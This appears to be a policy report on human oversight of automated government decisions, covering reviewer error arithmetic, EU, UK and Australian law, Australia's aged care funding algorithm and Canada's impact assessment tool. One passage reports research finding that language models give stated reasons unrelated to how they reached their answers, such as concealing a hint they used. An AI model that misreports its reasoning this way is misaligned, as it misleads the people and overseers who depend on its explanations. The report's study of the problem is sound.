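The outcome depends on three figures:

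| Errors by the system in 1,000 cases | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.5% | about 35 |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 29 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 136 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | about 26 |

If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, it produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer's catch rate is more than 19 times the rate of wrongful changes. The catch rate must be more than four times as high if the system makes 200 errors, and more than 99 times as high if it makes ten. With ten errors, the same reviewer would more than double the number of mistakes. Human review therefore helps most when the system is poor, which is also when the agency has the best reason not to use it. As a system improves, its reviewers must become much better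 for review to reduce errors.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all proposals to cancel a payment, and the reviewer can only stop a cancellation. The reviewer saves 20 people from wrongly losing their income, but lets 19 people keep payments they should have lost. Errors fall by only one, but many people would think the exchange worthwhile, because the government can bear a small overpayment more easily than a family can bear a month without money. The case for review is weaker if the reviewer can also turn correct approvals into refusals.

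The time needed for review increases with the number of cases. At 20 minutes each, 400,000 cases take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 83 full-time staff if each works 1,600 hours a year. An agency that announces human review of all 400,000 decisions but budgets for four reviewers is allowing about one minute per case.

At the rates in the first row, those 133,000 hours would reduce errors by only 400. The agency could do better by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose they get 40,000 cases containing 12,000 of the system's 20,000 errors. They correct 4,800 errors and introduce 560, a net gain of 4,240 for about 13,300 hours. But the other 8,000 errors would take effect unreviewed, including any caused by a fault the selection method was not designed to catch. If the selection were no better than random, the net gain would be 40. Reviewers should therefore also see some random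 cases, to find out what the selection method misses.

### When the law counts a human as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need the last exception. The wording leaves a loophole, since an agency could employ someone to click "approve" and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant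 information.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and passed the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

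The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It was also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants might have no right to learn from the credit agency how it had calculated the score, and the lender would not know. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the ruling depended on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object.

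The same reasoning could apply to a government contractor that sends fraud scores to a welfare agency. If officers suspend payments in almost every case with a high score, the score is probably the decision, even though an officer signs each suspension. The judgment concerned scores passed to a separate organisation, so it is less clear how it applies to a score from another team in the same agency, but the rule against token involvement could produce the same result.

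The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Solely automated decisions are now generally allowed if the organisation has a lawful basis, tells people about the decisions, and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which will matter for many disability benefits.

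Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data Protection Act 2018 now uses the same words for police and other law enforcement bodies, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers how organisations can work out whether their decisions meet the test. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

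Under both laws, a caseworker who weighs the system's advice against the rest of the file is meaningfully involved in the decision, but an approver who does not read the file is not. Monitoring the whole system does not involve a person in individual decisions, so decisions with no other human involvement are solely automated. If officials examine only the cases a program selects, the decisions in the remaining cases are also solely automated.

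Meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from a prohibition in EU law and usually from the new safeguards in UK law. A UK agency that wrongly treats a hurried signature as meaningful involvement may therefore fail to offer the person a way to contest the result, though ordinary rights of appeal still apply.

Applying either law also requires a way to tell whether reviewers are really reviewing. The rate at which reviewers disagree with the system can identify an officer who never disagrees, which some official guidance treats as a warning sign, but it cannot show whether disagreement does any good. The reviewer in the first row of the table changes 39 outputs in 1,000 and leaves 49 errors. A reviewer who changed 39 at random would have the same rate of disagreement but would leave about 85 errors. A low rate also does not prove carelessness, because a careful officer will almost always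 agree with a system that is almost always right.

Proving automation bias in a particular case is even harder. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that showing an overseer was wrongly influenced requires knowing the right outcome, which people may dispute when the issue is fairness. The paper considers expert testimony the only viable method of proof for now.

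### A person in every case or a better-tested system

An official who talks to the applicant can learn things that the system has no record of and that testing would not reveal, as Services Australia's officers did with job seekers. Officials can also spot failures that nobody thought to test for. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault sometimes miscalculated the risk scores shown to call screeners, who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate, and staff overrode many of the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined those decisions and cites research in which time pressure increased over-reliance and social accountability reduced automation bias.

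Accuracy aside, a person facing a serious loss may be owed a human judgement. *Better together* likewise connects human oversight to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy. Front-line staff can also warn their managers about a bad system, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt, and an agency that removes these staff loses their warnings. But Taylor's warnings did not stop the scheme, so this protection also depends on somebody senior listening.

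Green argues that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm without a human checking it, they should improve it or stop using it, because there is little evidence that the human makes it safe. Human oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the investigators, but the chief, not the officers, was responsible for the choice to use the system, and he admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

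Testing also takes much less time than reviewing every case. The agency with 400,000 cases could spend two hours on each of 5,000 test files, or 10,000 hours in total, which is less than a tenth of what full review would take. A reviewer who comes across a faulty rule corrects only that case and may see the same fault again in later ones.

For decisions on objective criteria, especially grants, the argument for testing the system is much stronger than the argument for having a person review each decision. Green suggests relying mainly on a trustworthy algorithm when decisions need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. An agency would still need someone to monitor the system and check random samples of its decisions.

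When a decision to take something away from someone depends on judgement, having an official hear the person first will be slow and expensive. An agency that cannot afford this should cancel fewer payments, because signing a computer's output would not supply the missing judgement. In most other cases, the agency should have to show that human checking works before relying on it as a safeguard. Green wrote in 2021 that no policy required agencies to test how people and an algorithm performed together before using the algorithm.

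Such a test can be small. An agency could secretly make the outputs wrong in 100 of 1,100 files and have its officers review them all in their usual working conditions. At 20 minutes a file, this would take about 370 hours. If the officers caught 40 of the errors, the agency could estimate their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the other 1,000 files would show how often they wrongly changed a correct output. Officers who know about the test may try harder than usual, and habits can change later. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The agency would therefore need to repeat the test once the system was in use, mixing wrong outputs into the ordinary workload and making sure none took effect.

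## Notice, reasons and the right to have a decision remade

Some of a system's wrong decisions will take effect however carefully officials check it. To overturn one, a person has to know that a computer was involved, understand why the decision went against them, and be able to take the complaint to a reviewer who can change the result.

Mr D, the subject of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), had a lawyer and knew what had gone wrong. He was in Australia on a bridging visa while the Department of Home Affairs considered his claim for protection. The department refused the claim, but a tribunal overturned the refusal and sent the claim back for a fresh decision. Another division of the tribunal, handling his wife's application, then ruled that it had no jurisdiction over his application because the first division had already dealt with it. The department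 recorded only that there was no jurisdiction. Its computer system then processed his case as if he had never made a valid appeal, and cancelled his visa in October 2023.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Officials twice refused Mr D a new visa, told him they could not review a decision already made, and discouraged him from complaining again. His employer had suspended him, so his family had no income for more than two months, until an officer granted his third application. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful. No one had checked the information that proved this, although the department had held it all along.

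### What the Commission recommended

Recommendation 2 only requires an agency to consider review while it is assessing a system. Five other recommendations in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (2021) cover what the person affected should receive:

- Recommendation 3 would require the government to tell people when it has materially used AI in an administrative decision about them, and how they can challenge it.
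- Recommendation 5 is that the government should not make an administrative decision at all if the decision-maker cannot produce reasons or a technical explanation for the person.
- Recommendation 6 would make clear that a legal right to reasons applies however the agency made the decision. The person could also ask for a technical explanation that an expert could check, and would have to receive it within a reasonable time.
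- Recommendation 7 would have an expert body write guidance on producing both.
- Recommendation 8 would guarantee merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally by an independent tribunal.

In Australia, when an Act requires written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act requires them to set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence behind those findings. But people can demand reasons only if a statute gives them that right, because the High Court held in Public Service Board v Osmond (1986) that the common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Recommendation 6 would therefore improve the reasons some people can already get, without extending the right to reasons to anyone else.

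A technical explanation describes how the system turned a particular person's data into a result. It would include the rules or the version of the model, the data used, the weight given to each item and how often the system is known to be wrong. Most people could not use it themselves, but a statistician helping a welfare group could, and one explanation might serve hundreds of clients. Recommendation 5 joins reasons and technical explanation with "or", so an agency could argue that either one is enough.

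### Finding out that a computer was involved

Australian agencies tell the public little about automation. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that could automate decisions under at least one of 64 statutes. Four disclosed that they did: the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on automation, although one referred to a policy that the regulator could not find.

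The 19 agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, since a statute can permit automation that an agency never uses. The regulator looked for outside evidence rather than asking the agencies what they did, and concluded that two of the 19 were probably automating decisions. One regulatory agency used a computer to calculate fees, but its website stated only that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The four agencies that disclosed automation were vague about how it worked.

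Publishing a web page also doesn't notify a woman that a computer decided her claim. Recommendation 3 would require the agency to tell her. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but these are general documents that few people read before they have a problem.

The Information Commissioner's office relies on an older duty to publish the rules and practices an agency uses to make decisions. Under section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act, a person must not suffer because of an unpublished rule if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the harm. Someone whose application failed because a program rejects every form with an empty box could argue that this section protects them.

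French law has a stronger penalty. Agencies must state in any administrative decision based on an algorithm that one was used, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without this statement is void. On request, the agency must disclose the data it used and the weights it applied to the person's case. Voiding the decision gives agencies a good reason to comply, but could threaten correct payments. Australia could avoid this by allowing only the person affected to rely on the omission.

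### Reasons and technical explanations for three systems

The value of separating reasons from a technical explanation depends on how the system works. Suppose a home help program awards 6 points for needing help to bathe, 5 for a fall in the past year, 4 for needing help to dress and 3 for living alone. Ten points earn level 2 and 15 earn level 3. A man who lives alone and needs help to bathe and dress scores 13, so he gets level 2. A letter describing his needs as "moderate" gives him nothing to dispute. If the letter lists his answers and points, he can see that the assessor recorded no falls. If he fell in March, his score should be 18 and his level 3.

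Because the formula is so short, the reasons and the technical explanation are almost identical. The man might still want to know why a fall is worth five points. The evidence for the weights belongs in the technical explanation, and he would probably need an expert to judge it.

The two documents differ much more for a machine-learning score. Suppose a fraud model with 300 inputs gives a woman a risk score of 0.81, and the agency suspends payments to anyone above 0.75. The agency's engineers can give an expert the model, her data and the error rates to examine. But a high score is neither a finding that the agency overpaid her nor evidence about what she did. Even if the scores are well calibrated, about 19 in every 100 people with her score will have done nothing wrong, and nobody can tell from the score whether she is one of them. The score may be a sensible reason to open her file, but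 the agency needs a fact from the file to justify suspending her payments, and the letter should give that fact as the reason.

Some agencies may prefer to tell people what would have changed the result, which can be very helpful but can also mislead. A simple program might flag anyone who has moved house three times or changed bank accounts in the past year. The woman has done both. Changing only one of these facts would leave her flagged, so a search for a single decisive fact finds nothing, although changing both would clear her. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs to try, plus larger combinations, and several of these may change the score enough. The agency could truthfully report any of those and still leave out the one she most needs to know about.

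A language model can give good reasons for a result that have little to do with how it reached that result. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but in 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a similar problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before answering. When it used a hint in the prompt, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

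Officials also write reasons after making up their minds, and may leave out the real one. With a model, though, testers can rerun the same case with one fact changed. If the letter gives a missing medical report as the reason for refusal, they can add the report and see whether the model approves the case. If it doesn't, the stated reason was false or incomplete. An agency can also avoid much of the problem by using a points formula to decide and the language model only to write the letter, since ordinary software can check the figures in the letter against the formula's record.

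The Commission was therefore right to ask for both documents. Reasons show whether the stated facts justify the decision in law, and a technical explanation helps an expert find out whether those facts produced it. However, an expert given the billions of weights in a large language model would learn almost nothing about one person's case. The guidance under Recommendation 7 would have to specify whether the results of tests like the one with the medical report count as a technical explanation. If they do not, a strict reading of Recommendation 5 would rule out using language models to make decisions.

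### The European ruling on explanations

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much information a person can demand about an automated decision, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that fall under Article 22. The customer and the credit company disagreed about whether the credit company had supplied enough.

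The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The court thought it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

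Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot exclude the customer's right whenever a trade secret is involved.

The regulation also binds public bodies. An agency that answered a request with only its source code would fail the European court's test, and one that sent only a readable summary would not satisfy Recommendation 6. Under the ruling, the right to an explanation applies only if the decision was solely automated or if someone drew strongly on an automated score, as in SCHUFA. An agency whose officials are meaningfully involved may therefore not owe this explanation. Recommendation 6 does not have this limit.

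### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Giving notice costs very little, because an agency can add a sentence to the letters its system already sends. A rules-based system can also print the reasons for a decision if it was designed to record each rule it applied. Adding that record years later may mean rebuilding the software, so it is better to settle this before the system is in use. Most of a technical explanation is the same for everyone, so an agency can reuse it. Merits review costs more, since every appeal takes a reviewer's time. Recommendation 8 covers any AI-informed administrative decision, however small, and a quick internal review might be enough for minor ones.

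Secrecy is a weaker reason for a public body to withhold an explanation than for a credit company, because an agency can refuse to buy a system it is not allowed to explain. In Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District (2017), a Texas school district scored teachers with a private company's secret formula. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores but could not check the calculations. A federal judge allowed their claim that this denied them due process to go to trial, and the district later settled. If a supplier has a legitimate secret, an agency could follow the European approach and show it to a court or regulator.

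The worry that people will game a published system is more serious, but only for some systems. Criteria for a benefit are supposed to be public. Someone who learns that the income limit is $900 a fortnight gains nothing unless they lie or arrange their affairs to fit, and officials can check for lies. Publishing the exact indicators used to detect fraud, however, would help people avoid them. An agency could keep the indicators from the public, show them to an independent auditor, and still give a suspect the facts from the file before acting against them.

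An interview about care needs lies somewhere in between. Families who know that a fall is worth five points may exaggerate, while those who don't know may leave out a fall because it seemed trivial or embarrassing. Publishing the points would help families who leave things out, and an assessor who visits the home has some chance of noticing exaggeration.

### The aged care tool nobody could override

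Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much help older Australians receive at home under the Support at Home program. A trained assessor interviews the person using the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that covers physical, cognitive and social needs. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so in principle it should be as easy to explain as the points formula.

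The eight levels are worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, being one level too low can cost a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. The article notes that the tool combines 11 instruments whose errors compound. If each were right for 95% of people and the errors were independent, only 57% of people would have 11 correct results. Some of the other 43% could still be at the right level, because a small error may make no difference and two errors can cancel out. The more serious criticism is that experts estimated how much support particular answers should lead to, and no public evidence shows that people who receive that support do well.

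Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override* reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised assessors in early guidance that they could override the Integrated Assessment Tool's result, but removed that power before launch. An email in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October, 18 days before the tool went live. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told a journalist that she felt "fury" about its use.

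The department defended the ban by arguing that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. Assessors' judgments do vary, and if assessors could raise levels freely, the cost might rise or other people might wait longer. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. But MP Rebekha Sharkie noted in Parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year, which makes it harder to blame the shortage on money alone. The minister, Sam Rae, attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity.

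Requests for review rose quickly. A Senate inquiry heard of 834, and by early June Liao's count had reached 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Liao calls this nearly a sixfold rise, but the 989 requests came in only about seven months, so the monthly rate was about ten times higher. Still, if assessors kept up the previous year's pace of a little over 200,000 assessments, fewer than 1% of the people they assessed sought review.

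By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures do not account for the other 65. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions on which they reached a result. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review.

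Politicians from several parties objected, and Liao reports that 21 signed an open letter calling for human oversight. On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and independent senator David Pocock, over Labor's opposition. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believed had understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the agency had used the tool, and allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm was wrong. The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accused the government of blocking it there.

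In June, the government had already announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. As the bill passed, Rae promised a new layer of intervention for contested results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Assessors could then refer complex cases to the department, reopen an assessment and amend the answers, but they still could not choose the level.

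### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he thought the department had misunderstood important parts of the law it had itself set up, and perhaps still did. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that one complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

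The department was one of the four that had disclosed their use of automation, yet Anderson called its tool a "technological black box". It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after the start. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A technical explanation is incomplete if an expert who has the published rules and a person's answers cannot work out that person's level.

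Anderson did not test whether the levels were clinically right or how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but providers earn more when clients have more funding, and a list of bad cases does not show how often errors occur. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody has yet published a study in which clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results and then compare their assessments with those results.

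His ten recommendations included changing the law so that assessors could substitute their own decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Ministers promised an independent review of the funding and priority rules, due to report in the first half of 2027. They also expect a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

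A Senate committee repeated the call a month later. Its interim report made 19 recommendations and urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) makes the fair point that an override does not repair the scoring. If a rule undervalues dementia, assessors have to notice and correct it in every case, and patients whose assessors don't will get too little support.

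### Rerunning the program and remaking the decision

An official who remakes a decision considers the person's situation afresh and can choose a different result. Aged care reviewers could only rerun the program. They could reassess someone and enter new answers, but the algorithm still set the level.

Rerunning the formula is enough when somebody has recorded a fact wrongly, like the man's fall in March, but it cannot correct a flaw in the formula itself. Suppose a woman's illness will leave her unable to walk within three months, but the questionnaire records only what she can do today. A reviewer who visits her, agrees that she needs more help and enters every answer accurately will get the same level of help as before.

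An assessor in this position might enter an answer she doesn't believe because it produces the level she thinks is right. The woman gets her care, but her record is false, and the formula will appear to have worked in the department's data. The department has also attributed wrong results to what assessors enter, which The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises. The department's review figures cannot show whether assessors or the formula caused the wrong results. If reviewers could change a level only by changing the answers, almost any successful review would look like an assessor's mistake, and cases where the formula was at fault would be among the 92 decisions they affirmed.

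Even so, reviewers should not always be able to depart from a program's result. If Parliament has fixed a tax rate, an official who picks a fairer one breaks the law, and the taxpayer is entitled only to a correct calculation. The case for remaking a decision is strong when the law aims at something the formula can only approximate, such as how much care a person needs. Letting every assessor depart from the formula could bring back inconsistency, and the experiments on human overseers give some reason to expect it. Letting only reviewers do so would limit the inconsistency and the cost, but would not help the large majority of people who never ask for a review. If reviewers had to record why they departed from the result, the department could use their reasons to find and fix faults in the formula for everybody.

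Merits review by a tribunal may not solve the problem, because the tribunal ordinarily has the same powers as the original decision-maker. If the law obliges an official to accept the algorithm's level, the tribunal may have to accept it too. Recommendation 8 would then give people an independent hearing that could end in another rerun of the algorithm.

The source of the ban on overriding the system matters because tribunals can depart from a policy or guide for good reason, but not from a valid legal rule. Scarr (2026) said in *Senate Speech* that he had found the ban in a user guide for assessors and that the Aged Care Rules did not mention it. Anderson concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Both can be right, since a law can withhold a power without expressly prohibiting its use, but on Anderson's reading, a new edition of the guide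 would not be enough to let assessors override the system. Before launch, an impact assessor can check whether anyone has that power by asking the agency to take a case in which every answer is right but the result is wrong, and to show who could correct it and under which provision.

### What a court can add

In judicial review, a court can decide whether the agency made the formula validly, whether the program follows the Act, and whether an official treated a rule as binding when the law left the matter open. A reviewer who only re-enters answers does not consider these questions. A ruling on any of them usually affects everybody in the same position. The court can also order the agency to hand over documents.

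But a court cannot decide that a woman needs level 6 rather than level 4. If it finds a legal error, it will normally set the decision aside and send her case back to the agency. The agency may then run the same answers through the program and reach the same level, unless the error was in the program or the court's ruling requires a person to consider her case. The court will not overturn a formula that is lawful but crude. The applicant usually has only 28 days to start a case under the main federal statute, and may have to pay the government's legal costs if she loses. A judgment after a year may come too late for someone with motor neurone disease.

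Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home help disabled people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm, and many people lost hours. Several of them sued in the Ledgerwood case. The software was found during the litigation to have handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had cut the hours of hundreds of people. In 2018 a judge struck down the new system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling also protected people who had never sued, but it allowed the state to try again with proper notice, and Arkansas later introduced a different algorithm.

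## How an impact assessment is carried out

Assessment methods in different countries share most of their steps. Officials describe the decision and the law behind it, work out whom it affects, and consult those people. They then test the system, rate the risks, choose safeguards, and decide whether to proceed. They publish the result and repeat the assessment when something important changes. Each step should produce a record that an outsider could check.

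An invented example shows what those records might contain. A housing agency pays a rent subsidy to 60,000 private tenants. By law, it must pay any household whose income is below a limit and whose rent exceeds 30% of that income. It may stop paying a tenant who fails, without reasonable excuse, to report a change in the household. The agency now wants software to grant or refuse subsidies using payroll and bank records. A machine-learning model would also use electricity records to score each household for the chance that an undeclared person lives there. If a household with a high score did not answer a letter within 14 days, the software would stop its payment.

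### Describing the decision and the people it affects

Some methods begin by screening systems, because assessing every spreadsheet would waste time. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, written for legislators to adapt, list the systems that always need an assessment and those that never do, and set out a screening procedure for the rest. A program that can stop someone's rent subsidy should always need an assessment.

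Officials would then write down every step from application to payment, with the legal provision that authorises it, the data it uses, and whether a person or a program performs it. They would write the income limit as arithmetic and mark the words "may" and "reasonable excuse" in the power to stop a payment. Lawyers should see this description before the agency signs a contract. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to consult their legal services from the concept stage of a project.

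The description should also explain why the agency wants the system. The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) begins with the system's purpose and necessity. The record should include a baseline, because the agency could otherwise call almost any result an improvement. For the rent subsidy, the baseline might be that officers now take three weeks and get 5% of decisions wrong.

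The system affects more people than the 60,000 tenants, because the bank records contain payments from housemates and the electricity records reveal something about everyone in the home. Officials should count each group that the system might treat differently. Suppose 6,000 of the tenants live in share houses, 9,000 have casual jobs and 2,500 cannot use the agency's website. The agency would need to reach some of those people by telephone or through a welfare group.

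Consultation is useful when officials learn something new from it. A tenants' union might explain that in many share houses one person signs the lease, collects everybody's rent and pays the landlord. If she earns $600 a week and two housemates each send her $250, the software would count her income as $1,100 and might refuse her application. The record of the consultation should state who raised this problem, when, and what the designers changed, because a list of meetings would not show whether anyone had listened. In Canada, departments have to record at what stage they consulted people, whether the consultation revealed concerns, and how they will deal with the feedback.

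### Testing accuracy and differences between groups

The union's warning tells the testers where to look. Suppose they take 1,000 old files, have experienced officers work out the correct answers, and run the files through the software:

| Tenants | Files | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share houses | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| All others | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The software's overall error rate is lower than the officers' 5%. But its error rate for share-house tenants is 22%, more than three times the officers' rate if they made mistakes in 6% of those files. At 22%, the software would make 1,320 wrong decisions across all 6,000 share-house tenants. An overall error rate would hide this, so a test report should give the rate for each group and separate wrongful refusals from overpayments.

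When a sample includes few people from a group, testers should add more files from that group rather than report that they found no problem. If the sample included only 20 tenants with a particular disability and the software got all 20 right, an error rate of almost 14% for that group would still be plausible, because software with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

An agency can test for group differences only if it knows who belongs to which group, and privacy law often discourages collecting that information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) eased this conflict by allowing organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Until then, the permission had covered only companies that provide high-risk systems. One reason the legislators gave was that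 biased eligibility tools for public permits or licences can prevent certain groups from using public services.

### Rating the risk in Canada

Canada rates risk with a scored questionnaire. Its Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for federal administration, made the assessment compulsory through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive applies to rules-based software as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that it also covers systems that only support a decision, so an agency cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign the result.

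The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The last column below gives invented scores for the rent subsidy.

| Risk area | What officials describe | Questions | Maximum | Rent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
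| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether its outputs can be explained, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The type of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and equality, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 | 27 |
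| Data | Personal information, security, sources, bias | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 91 |

The rent subsidy's 91 points are 54% of the maximum. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a project earns at least 80% of these points, the tool takes 15% off its raw score to get its current score. Otherwise, the two scores are the same.

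The resulting percentage puts the system in one of four levels, which determine what the department must do. These were the main duties in the 2023 text of the directive:

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
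| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of each refusal | Individual explanation of each refusal | Individual explanation of each refusal |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human must decide | Human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
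| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system would affect people of different genders and other groups.

The Government of Canada amended the directive and the tool on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and strengthened testing and monitoring. The 2024 proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, extended client notice to Level I and required a senior official to approve every system. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to use them to correct faults. It kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV, and according to the 2026 tool page, human involvement still increases with the level.

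### How the rent subsidy moves down a level

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. If the housing agency were Canadian and earned 50 of the 77 mitigation points (65%) the first time, it would get no deduction. Its score would stay at 54%, in Level III, where a human must make the final decision.

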